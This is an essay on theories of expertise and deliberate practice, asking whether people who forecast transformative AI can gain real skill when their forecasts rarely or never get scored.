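# Expertise as trained skill and the forecasting of transformative AI

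## Expertise as trained performance

Expertise is an unusually high level of knowledge or skill in a particular field, such as surgery, chess or weather forecasting. Psychologists study how people acquire it, and philosophers ask what it consists of and how outsiders can recognise it. One influential family of theories holds that it comes mainly from practice: experts attempt a task many times, find out how each attempt went, and adjust. These theories raise a problem for people who forecast transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Policymakers and funders already use their estimates, but transformative AI has not arrived, so forecasters have not been able to compare a forecast of its arrival with the actual date and adjust.

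### What makes someone an expert

Philosophers who study testimony tend to define expertise in terms of truth. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposed that an expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because most people could be badly wrong about a field, Goldman also required an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs, though he admitted that the threshold was vague. An expert must also be able to use this information to reach true answers to new questions.

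Goldman also separated the main questions of a field from questions about its evidence, such as which arguments exist and what prominent researchers think of them. Someone who knows the evidence thoroughly but gets the main questions wrong is an expert only in a weak sense. In AI forecasting, a person can qualify in the weak sense by knowing the surveys, trend lines and arguments about when transformative AI will come. Nobody can yet check whether that person is also right about when it will come, as the strong sense requires.

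A truth-based account of expertise is appealing because it gives expert authority an objective basis, as Watson explains in *Expertise and Cognition*. On this account, climate scientists have more authority than climate sceptics because more of their beliefs about the climate are true. But somebody has to work out whose beliefs are true, and asking other experts raises the same question about them. Watson also cites Copernicus, Kepler and Newton, whom most people would call experts even though physicists now reject much of what they believed.

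On the rival account, which defines expertise by performance, an expert is someone who reliably does better than others at the tasks of the field. Stichter's *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts* takes this view from the psychological research and notes that experts often cannot explain how they do what they do. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of skill. Ericsson, Prietula and Cokely's *The Making of an Expert* (2007), which holds that expertise should produce measurably superior results, describes a blind tasting held in Paris in 1976. Nine French wine experts gave the highest scores to Californian wines and often took them for French ones. They presumably knew a great deal about wine, but their results did not show the superior palate that people credited them with.

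Researchers in this tradition agree that practice matters but disagree about the details. Watson, in *Expertise and Performance*, contrasts Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who described five stages from novice to expert, with the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who emphasized deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, trace this form of training to the individual teaching at music academies.

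For forecasters, the two accounts lead to much the same test, which is their track record. Goldman conceded that the line between knowledge and skill is not sharp, and thought that a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. His example is a claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only a specialist could judge that claim in 2000, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it by looking up. Somebody who repeatedly gets such claims right evidently knows something that other people do not. A forecast of transformative AI is also hard to judge now and easier to judge later, but there is no series of similar forecasts that have already been checked.

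### The practice loop

A practice loop is a repeated cycle of attempting a task, learning the outcome and correcting the next attempt. Darts is about as plain a case as exists: a player throws, sees the dart land low, and aims higher. van Beers, van der Meer and Veerman (2013), in *What Autocorrelation Tells Us about Motor Variability*, describe the correction with a simple model, which in rough form is

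next aim = last aim − B × last error + noise

Here B is the share of the error that the player corrects. They simulated 45 throws under different values of B. With B at 0, the player ignores where the darts land, so small errors of aim pile up and the throws wander across the board. With B at 1, the player corrects the whole error every time. This overcorrects, because part of each miss comes from a twitch of the arm that will not recur, and so the throws jump from one side of the target to the other. The best value in their simulation was 0.39.

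Eight league players and nine beginners then made 180 throws each and could see where every dart landed. The beginners overcorrected, while the league players showed almost no sign of doing so. The league players were also older, but the natural interpretation is that practice had taught them how much weight to give a single result as well as how to throw. Forecasters need the same judgment, since one surprising outcome can be luck.

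An experiment in *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions* (Ikegami and Ganesh, 2017) comes closer to forecasting, because the players had to predict. Sixteen expert darts players watched videos of a novice throwing, with the dart's flight and landing masked, and guessed which of 11 zones it had hit. An experimenter told them the right answer after each guess, and they got better over 120 throws. In another version, the experimenters withheld the answers, and the players improved significantly less. The experimenters had also misled the players in that version about what the novice was aiming at, so the missing answers may not explain the whole difference.

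The players also threw darts themselves, in a room that went dark as the dart left the hand. They then marked where they thought it had landed, and at the start of the sessions their guesses were off by less than 3 cm on average. In sessions where they watched bowling videos between turns, their throws did not drift significantly over 50 darts in the dark. So people who have practised thousands of times with feedback can do without it for a while, apparently because they can feel how a throw went. This offers little reassurance about AI forecasting, because nobody has made thousands of AI forecasts and seen how each turned out.

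### What "transformative AI" means

The definition comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he gave a more detailed version too, under which any one of the following would do:

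- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of its wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers
- a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition

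Transformative AI is a broader term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or outperforms people across nearly all intellectual work. A system could transform the world by advancing a few fields of science and still fall short of AGI. Many forecasts are about AGI anyway, because it is somewhat easier to define.

Readers often underestimate how large a change Karnofsky meant. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The shift after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. It is unclear which advances would count as transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that Karnofsky's examples do not show what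 it would take for them to cause a change that large.

Forecasts of transformative AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from one survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasters need to know which outcome a forecast was about before they can learn from the result.

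### When, what, and how likely a catastrophe

People tend to conflate judgments about when transformative AI will arrive, what it will do, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about all three in a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The respondents are AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Some of their answers can be checked within months, while others may not be checkable until 2100.

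Forecasters can check predictions about the next step in AI capability within a year. The evaluation group METR measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, when the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Whole surveys are now built around one-year forecasts, including the one in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compares the forecasts with results. The closest equivalent measure for harm is probably financial loss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major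 Risks from AI* (2026) includes predictions of the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI: $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly through 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly.

More of AI's effects on society can be checked over a decade or so. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity and assist in 18% of US work hours in 2030. The median expert also gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. If such an event does happen, the median expert gave it an even chance of happening by 2035.

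Some of these questions can resolve early. In the 2025 results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. The question resolves "yes" as soon as mathematicians accept a proof found with AI, but it can't resolve "no" until the 2040 deadline. Anyone who learns only from questions that resolve early will therefore see too many fast successes.

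The most important forecasts cannot be scored until the event happens or the deadline passes. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. The median expert also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. At most one of these two estimates can be tested, because at most one of the two scenarios will happen.

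Even after transformative AI arrives, forecasters might not learn promptly whether they were right. Muehlhauser points out that by 1810 the industrial revolution may already have made its eventual effects all but certain, though most of them had not yet happened. People living then could not have scored a forecast about the industrial revolution.

### Calibration and the Brier score

When outcomes do arrive, forecasters have standard ways to learn from them. One is to check their calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes a long run of days, because a 70% forecast allows for either rain or sun on any single day.

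The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. If it rains on 70% of such days, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21. She would average 0.30 if she said 100% to sound confident and 0.25 if she said 50% to be cautious, so she does best by stating the probability she believes.

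Calibration alone takes little skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. This policy has a Brier score of 0.21, while a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones will get a lower (better) score.

Both tools work badly on rare events and single cases. If one forecaster gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, another gives 10%, and none occurs, their Brier scores will be 0.0004 and 0.01. Those scores are close, even though the forecasts differed by a factor of five. Similarly, Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Whatever happens by 2036, that one result will not show whether 10% was a sensible number. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration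 among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

Weather forecasters get a new result every morning, but people who forecast transformative AI get results only on smaller, nearer-term questions. It is not obvious that getting better at those questions makes anyone better at forecasting transformative AI itself. Is there any way to practice such judgments with feedback, and if not, what could replace that practice?

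## What deliberate practice requires, and whether forecasting AI can meet it

The best-known theory of how practice makes experts grew out of a study of violin students. Its requirements for that practice are fairly exact, so we can check whether people who forecast AI could meet each one.

### The Berlin violinists

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared three groups of ten students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors had picked out the "best violinists" as possible international soloists. The "good violinists" studied in the same department. The "music teachers", named for their most likely career, studied in the music education department, which had lower admission standards. The groups were similar in age and had the same mix of men and women. The researchers also interviewed ten middle-aged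 members of two leading Berlin orchestras.

Every violinist estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good violinists 5,301 and the music teachers 3,420. The orchestra players, recalling practice from about three decades earlier, averaged 7,336 hours, almost the same as the best violinists. When the students rated how much various activities improved their playing, 27 of the 30 gave practising alone their highest mark.

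The students also kept a diary for a week. The best and the good violinists both practised alone for about 24 hours that week, and the music teachers for about 9. The evidence that the best students had practised more than the good ones therefore comes entirely from what they remembered about their childhoods. These memories may not be very accurate, since the students overestimated even their current practice by about five hours a week.

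Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice could "largely" account for differences in final performance, even among elite performers. This is a strong claim to base on a correlation, since talented children might practise more because they can hear themselves improving. The researchers acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to address this possibility.

Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* turned the result into a "10,000-hour rule", which Ericsson and Harwell reject. They point out that the data showed no special threshold, and that winners of international piano competitions probably need about 25,000 hours. Gladwell also counted public performances and ordinary work as practice, which are a different kind of activity under the theory.

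### What counts as deliberate practice

Ericsson and Harwell restate the conditions for deliberate practice roughly as follows:

- A well-qualified teacher works with the student individually, judges what the student could improve before the next lesson, and recommends techniques that are known to work.
- The teacher sets a goal that the student can hold in mind, such as how a passage should sound.
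- The student gets immediate feedback on each attempt.
- The student tries again repeatedly, correcting each attempt and gradually approaching the goal.

Feedback is the condition most obviously relevant to forecasting. Ericsson and colleagues reviewed laboratory research on learning and concluded that without adequate feedback even highly motivated people improve very little.

Hardly any activity outside music meets all of these conditions, so Ericsson and Harwell distinguish several lesser kinds of practice. Purposeful practice, such as serious chess study, is solitary work on a particular weakness, with feedback but without regular guidance from a teacher. Structured practice is group training under a coach, who cannot tailor it to each player. Naive practice is just doing the activity, as when people play tennis with friends or do their jobs.

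Doing a job is usually a poor way to practise it. Ericsson and colleagues give the example of a baseball batter, who may get only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can get several hundred tries. People at work also tend to stick to methods they trust, because mistakes can have serious consequences.

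Long experience can therefore add little to skill. Ericsson and Harwell describe a comparison of expert pianists in which the older group had practiced alone for about 58,000 hours and the younger group for about 18,000. The older pianists played no better, probably because much of their later practice went into keeping up skills they already had. *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice on the Development of Superior Expert Performance* (Ericsson, 2006) describes similar cases from the professions. Financial experts did not reliably give better stock advice than novices, and general physicians diagnosed heart sounds and X-rays less accurately the longer they had been out of training.

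So twenty years of work in AI is not much evidence that someone can forecast it. A researcher who follows the field closely and gives a date for transformative AI when a journalist asks is doing naive practice at best. A forecaster who answers a set of questions every year, checks the results and tries to work out why she was wrong is doing something close to purposeful practice.

### The dispute over how much practice explains

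Researchers in this debate agree that people need training to reach a high level, but they disagree about how far differences in training explain why some people end up better than others. They usually measure this as the share of variance in performance that practice statistically accounts for, which is the square of the correlation between practice and performance. For example, a correlation of about 0.45 between practice and chess ratings would mean that practice accounts for 20% of the variance in ratings.

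*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies covering more than 11,000 people and found that practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall. A later correction slightly changed the figures for individual fields. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) objected that the pooled studies counted lectures, team training and watching sport on television as practice. They kept only the results that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, which left 14. The table shows the share of variance explained in each analysis, with the 2019 figures calculated from Ericsson and Harwell's correlations.

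| Field | 2014, as published | 2014, corrected | 2019 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 25% (5 results) |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 50% (3 results) |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 34% (5 results) |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 10% (1 result) |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | no eligible results |

Across all 14 results the correlation was 0.54, which means that practice explained 29% of the variance. Ericsson and Harwell then adjusted for measurement error, because people misremember how much they practised and a single test of performance is partly luck. The adjustment divides the variance explained by the reliability of each measure, where a reliability of 1 would mean no error. They assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

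0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

That would make practice the main explanation. But *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) noted that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher. With 0.8 for both measures, the estimate drops to 46%. Whether practice explains most of the differences between people therefore depends on an assumption about how well they remember their training.

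Even if the true share is high, people vary greatly in how much practice they need. Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, cite a study of chess players who took between 3,016 and 23,608 hours to reach master level. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of the slower players had spent years playing socially without trying to improve, which may explain part of the gap.

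The violin study has not held up very well. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated it in Cleveland with 13 students in each of three groups. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the purpose of the study. By the age of 18 the best violinists had practised for an average of 8,224 hours, the good violinists for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The difference between the best and the good was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what the theory predicts. The sample of 39 students is still small, and the Cleveland students had entered far more competitions successfully than the Berlin ones, so they may have been stronger players, at a level where extra hours matter less. But the less accomplished students had again practised much less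 than the others, so the replication mainly weakens the claim that hours of practice separate the very good from the best.

Researchers have also long disagreed about what "deliberate practice" means. In *Toward a cumulative science of expertise*, Macnamara and Hambrick (2020) accused Ericsson and his co-authors of first calling studying Scrabble alone deliberate practice, then relabelling the same activity as merely purposeful practice. Ericsson (2020) replied in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* that the 1993 definition had always required a teacher, and that studying Scrabble alone had only ever met some of the criteria. Critics had quoted his statement that teachers "or the performers themselves" could design the practice. He explained that he had meant "and/or", since advanced students adapt the exercises their teachers set.

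The critics have the stronger argument, because a theory is hard to test if its supporters decide afterwards which practice counted. Hambrick and colleagues list studies that Ericsson had cited as evidence for deliberate practice but rejected when the 2014 meta-analysis used them, including his own work on darts players and spelling-bee contestants. Macnamara and Maitra add that the Berlin students' estimates apparently covered all their solitary practice, whether or not a teacher had designed it.

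Data from both camps suggest that somebody could get quite far without a teacher, provided the other conditions hold, which should give forecasters some encouragement. In Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, performance correlated about as well with self-guided practice (0.51) as with practice under a teacher (0.56), and the difference was not significant. Macnamara and Maitra likewise found that teacher-designed practice explained no more of the variance than practice alone. Teachers may still matter, since people who practise by themselves may have borrowed their methods from teachers and books.

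The table's cell for professions is empty because no study of a profession met Ericsson and Harwell's criteria. The evidence for the theory therefore comes almost entirely from music, games and sport, where it is easy to see who is good. Applying the theory to professional judgment, including forecasting, is an extrapolation.

### Whether AI forecasting meets the conditions

Forecasts about AI differ so much in how soon they resolve that a single verdict on whether they allow deliberate practice would be misleading. One-year questions about benchmarks, such as where METR's time-horizon record will stand in December, resolve soonest, while questions about the arrival of transformative AI take the longest.

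A forecaster who wants a teacher needs one with proven skill. Ericsson gives the example of Tarot reading, where students may be keen and do every exercise an experienced reader sets, but are very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures. For one-year benchmark questions, past scores can show who has done well, although it takes more than a few rounds to tell skill from luck. Nobody has a track record on the arrival of transformative AI, so a beginner can find teachers who know the arguments well but can't check whether any of them is good at predicting it.

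Forecasting transformative AI also lacks an established method to teach. Violin teachers draw on centuries of experience with which exercises work. People who forecast benchmarks could develop a more modest version of this by extending a trend in several ways and keeping whichever way does best. Forecasters of transformative AI have many methods, including expert surveys and extrapolation from trends in computing power, but no way yet to tell which works best.

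One-year questions largely meet the requirement for a defined target. METR's time horizon is a number, so a question about its value on December 31 has a definite answer. The target changes over the years, because forecasters need new benchmarks once models have mostly solved the old ones. Transformative AI is a much vaguer target, and changing a question's wording can shift a forecast by decades.

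Skill gained by practising on the well-defined target may not carry over, because skills can be narrow even within music. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study of sight-reading, which is playing an unfamiliar piece without preparation. The hours musicians had spent accompanying other performers significantly predicted how well they sight-read, but their hours of deliberate practice towards becoming a soloist did not. A forecaster could likewise become good at predicting benchmark scores and still have little idea of when AI will change the economy.

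Feedback on one-year questions is slow by the standards of the theory, although some results arrive well before the year ends. A violinist, for comparison, hears a wrong note at once. A bigger problem is that a result may not show what to change. Ericsson and Harwell mention video recordings of young children who practised their instruments by playing straight through a piece a few times, and who hardly improved because they could not recognise their mistakes. Similarly, a forecaster who learns that her number was too low may not know whether she misjudged investment in AI, the pace of research or the benchmark itself. Writing down her reasons beforehand would help her identify the mistake.

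With transformative AI, even this sort of feedback is missing. Forecasters see plenty of relevant news, but they need a theory to interpret it, and that theory is what they want to test. If models improve quickly on benchmarks while the economy barely changes, one forecaster may conclude that transformative AI is close and another that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and neither finds out who was right.

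Deliberate practice also requires repetition. A violinist can play the same bar again with nothing else changed. A benchmark forecaster tries again a year later, with different models and perhaps a different test, which is probably similar enough to correct a general habit, such as always expecting too little progress. Transformative AI will arrive at most once. People do revise their predicted dates, sometimes every few months, but they are responding to news rather than correcting a known miss. They could keep doing this for twenty years without learning whether any revision was an improvement.

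One-year benchmark questions allow a slow form of purposeful practice, and the shortage of proven teachers may not matter much. Forecasting transformative AI doesn't fully meet any of the conditions for deliberate practice. The lack of feedback is the main problem, because without outcomes nobody can identify good teachers, test methods or correct errors.

### How many lessons a forecaster gets

The frequency of feedback also matters. A weather forecaster may score 250 next-day forecasts a year, or 7,500 over a 30-year career. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts about AI gets three non-overlapping rounds in the same 30 years. Starting a new forecast every year would produce 21 results, but consecutive forecasts would share nine of their ten years, so the extra results would add little.

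Asking many questions in each round helps a lot if the questions are independent, but questions about AI tend to share causes. If a new training method makes models improve much faster than a forecaster expected, her forecasts for coding, mathematics and office work will probably all be too low. Even if she misses a hundred questions, most of those misses will have the same cause, so she will learn much less from them than from a hundred independent misses.

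A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that a forecaster makes n forecasts, that her errors all have the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of her average error is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m fully independent forecasts it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative about her average error:

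m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.3, m is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3 independent lessons. The 0.3 is assumed for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.1 would give about 9 lessons, and one of 0.6 fewer than 2. Adding questions soon stops helping, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand questions give only about 3.3 lessons.

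On these numbers, a forecaster who answered three rounds of 100 ten-year questions would get about ten independent lessons in her whole career. The weather forecaster makes ten forecasts in two working weeks, although successive days are not completely independent either. If she answered 100 one-year questions each year instead, with the same correlation, the first forecaster would get about 33 lessons in a decade, assuming that each year's surprises are unrelated to those of the year before.

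The calculation slightly understates what a forecaster can learn, because it covers only her average error, meaning whether she generally expects too much or too little. She can also compare her errors on different groups of questions, and a surprise that pushes every answer in the same direction largely cancels out in that comparison. If her forecasts were far too low on coding but only slightly too low on the use of AI in offices, even a single round may teach her something about which parts of AI progress she understands worst. She would still have very little idea whether her dates for transformative AI are too early or too late.

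## Stages of skill and the conditions for sound intuition

Experts often know what to do without working it out. A chess grandmaster usually sees a good move within seconds, and an experienced AI researcher may feel that a certain date for transformative AI is about right. Theories of expertise differ on where such intuitions come from, but according to most, an intuition deserves trust only if the person has learned from a great many outcomes.

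### The five Dreyfus stages

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argue that beginners follow rules and gradually leave them behind as they pass through five stages. The brothers developed this model partly in opposition to engineers who interviewed experts and programmed the experts' rules into computers. These engineers assumed that experts follow rules, perhaps unconsciously.

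A novice driver follows rules that require no experience, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner has handled enough real situations to respond also to cues that are hard to put into words. She changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing, and she can tell a drunk driver from an impatient one.

With more experience, the learner notices more cues than she can attend to. The competent performer copes by choosing a goal and ignoring cues that are irrelevant to it. A competent chess player may decide to attack the enemy king and stop worrying about the weaknesses this creates in her own position. Nobody can give her a reliable rule for when to do this, so she feels responsible for the result.

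Dreyfus and Dreyfus think people advance further because of this emotional involvement. Successes strengthen a response and failures weaken it, until the proficient performer sees what needs doing without having to choose a goal, though she still has to work out how to do it. A proficient driver approaching a wet bend feels that she is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator, while an expert does the right one without deciding.

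The Dreyfuses estimate that reaching that last stage requires seeing how tens of thousands of situations turn out. A chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. Stuart Dreyfus once had the international master Julio Kaplan add numbers, read out at about one per second, while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

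### Where an AI forecaster would stop

A novice AI forecaster could begin with a rule such as "extend the trend of the last three years". After watching AI systems solve several benchmarks that were once hard, she might become an advanced beginner who notices when scores on a test are nearing the maximum, or when a company has published only its best results. At the competent stage, she would commit to a view of what matters most, such as computing power or how quickly firms adopt new tools, and give other evidence less attention.

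She can do all of this without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. But to move from competence to proficiency on the Dreyfus model, she would need to find out which of her choices worked, and she cannot do that for transformative AI.

She might progress further with one-year benchmark questions, since she would learn the results. But she would get only about 33 independent lessons in a decade, by the earlier calculation, which is far fewer than tens of thousands. She is unlikely to become an expert in the Dreyfuses' sense even at forecasting benchmarks.

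She might well feel like an expert. After she has heard the same arguments for years, a date may come to mind immediately and seem obvious. An expert's judgments come the same way, so the feeling does not help her tell which stage she has reached.

### Whether experts deliberate

Critics of the model think it leaves out much of the thinking that experts do. Stichter objects that it describes performance at each stage but hardly explains how people improve, other than by gaining experience. In the psychological research, people improve through deliberate practice, and they have to keep it up after they become experts. The philosopher Barbara Montero has challenged the idea that thinking about a skill disrupts it. According to Watson's *Expertise and Performance*, Montero argues that the evidence for this comes mostly from amateurs, or from laboratory conditions unlike real performance.

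This disagreement affects what people should do after a mistake. The Dreyfuses imagine a driver who overtakes dangerously and narrowly avoids an accident. If he works out what went wrong and adopts a stricter rule for overtaking, they expect him to remain merely competent. They think he is more likely to become an expert if he lets the fright sink in without analysing it. This might work for drivers, who get plenty of chances to learn, but it seems like bad advice for a forecaster who gets a few results a year and needs to learn as much as possible from each.

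The Dreyfuses answer the charge that their experts never think by saying that the best experts reflect when they have time, which they call "deliberative rationality". Such an expert examines her intuition, tries to see the situation in other ways and consults people who disagree with her, but she does not go back to following rules. Consistent with this, Stichter reports that when skilled decision makers abandoned their first plan for a later one, the later plan was significantly worse on average.

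I think the critics are right about how people learn, and the Dreyfuses' answer mostly concerns people who are already experts.

Deliberative rationality also needs an intuition grounded in experience to examine, and nobody has one about the arrival of transformative AI. Intuition is not the only way to reach a high standard, since chess programs that relied mainly on calculation later beat the best human players. A person with five seconds per move, however, may have to rely on intuition.

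### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the most influential account of when to trust intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, but after several years of discussion they reported that they agreed on most of the issues that mattered.

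Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, grew out of research on chess masters and fire commanders. The commanders usually considered only one option, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two options. Other researchers in this tradition studied nurses who could spot dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but detailed interviews about particular cases revealed the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

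Kahneman's heuristics and biases tradition owes much to a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl. In almost all of the about 20 studies it covered, simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than clinicians did. Kahneman had seen a similar failure of judgment in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were practically worthless, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He called this the "illusion of validity".

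The two traditions also used different standards. Klein's side compared professionals with their most successful colleagues, and Kahneman's side compared them with a formula that made the best use of the same information. A clinician can be much better than a beginner and still be less accurate than the formula, so some of the apparent conflict was about what counts as good judgment.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings to mind something the expert has learned before. They concluded that it can develop only under two conditions:

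- The environment is valid, meaning that there are stable relationships between cues that people can identify and what happens later.
- The person has had enough opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

A burning building probably gives signs that it is about to collapse, so a fire commander can learn them. Public information is unlikely to show which way a share price will move, because traders would already have acted on it. A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their chances.

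A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill, and weak evidence can make them very confident if it all supports the same conclusion. When an expert offers a date for transformative AI, asking how she could have learned to make such predictions is more useful than asking how sure she is.

Being skilled at one task can also make people overconfident about another. Kahneman and Klein call uneven skill across a person's tasks "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at reviewing accounts and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Stichter cites research on physicians whose competence varied so much between cases that examiners needed 14 to 18 cases to assess them reliably.

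AI researchers are probably another example. They often find out fairly quickly whether an experiment worked, but they get no comparable feedback on forecasts of how AI will change society. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of researchers, acknowledges that the respondents have no known special skill at forecasting, but describes them as among the people best placed to make educated guesses because they know the technology and how it has progressed.

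### The verdict on long-term political forecasts

Kahneman and Klein are much harsher about long-term political forecasts. They place these forecasts, along with predictions of individual share prices, in a roughly "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Their main evidence is a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experienced experts were no better at such political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein took the consistency of this failure as a sign that the task itself was impossible. They ask readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which would have made the twentieth century very different in ways nobody could specify.

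This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Long-term forecasters also lack rapid feedback, so they would have trouble learning even if the events were fairly predictable. We would expect experts and newspaper readers to tie in either case. A good substitute for feedback might improve forecasts of transformative AI if missing feedback is the main problem, but no training will help if its arrival is inherently unpredictable.

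The predictability of AI progress may depend on what drives it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from "insight", which requires new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games, for example, often come out later than planned, but the estimates are generally not wildly wrong. Insight is much harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance what the missing ideas are or how many are needed. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI mainly needs more computing power therefore has more reason to expect a valid environment than one who thinks it needs several new ideas, provided she is right about what it needs.

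Even where intuition fails, a formula can sometimes do better than chance. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgments were better in 63 studies and the experts' in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the advantage comes from the fact that a formula always gives the same answer to the same information. But building a formula requires a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that don't change too much. For transformative AI, there is no set of past arrivals to fit a formula to.

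### Shanteau's task features

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau tried to explain why some professions produce real experts and others do not. He suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied fields such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

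Armstrong and Sotala reproduce the features that separated the two groups, which are roughly as follows:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they make decisions about things | they make decisions about behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| problems are more predictable | problems are less predictable |
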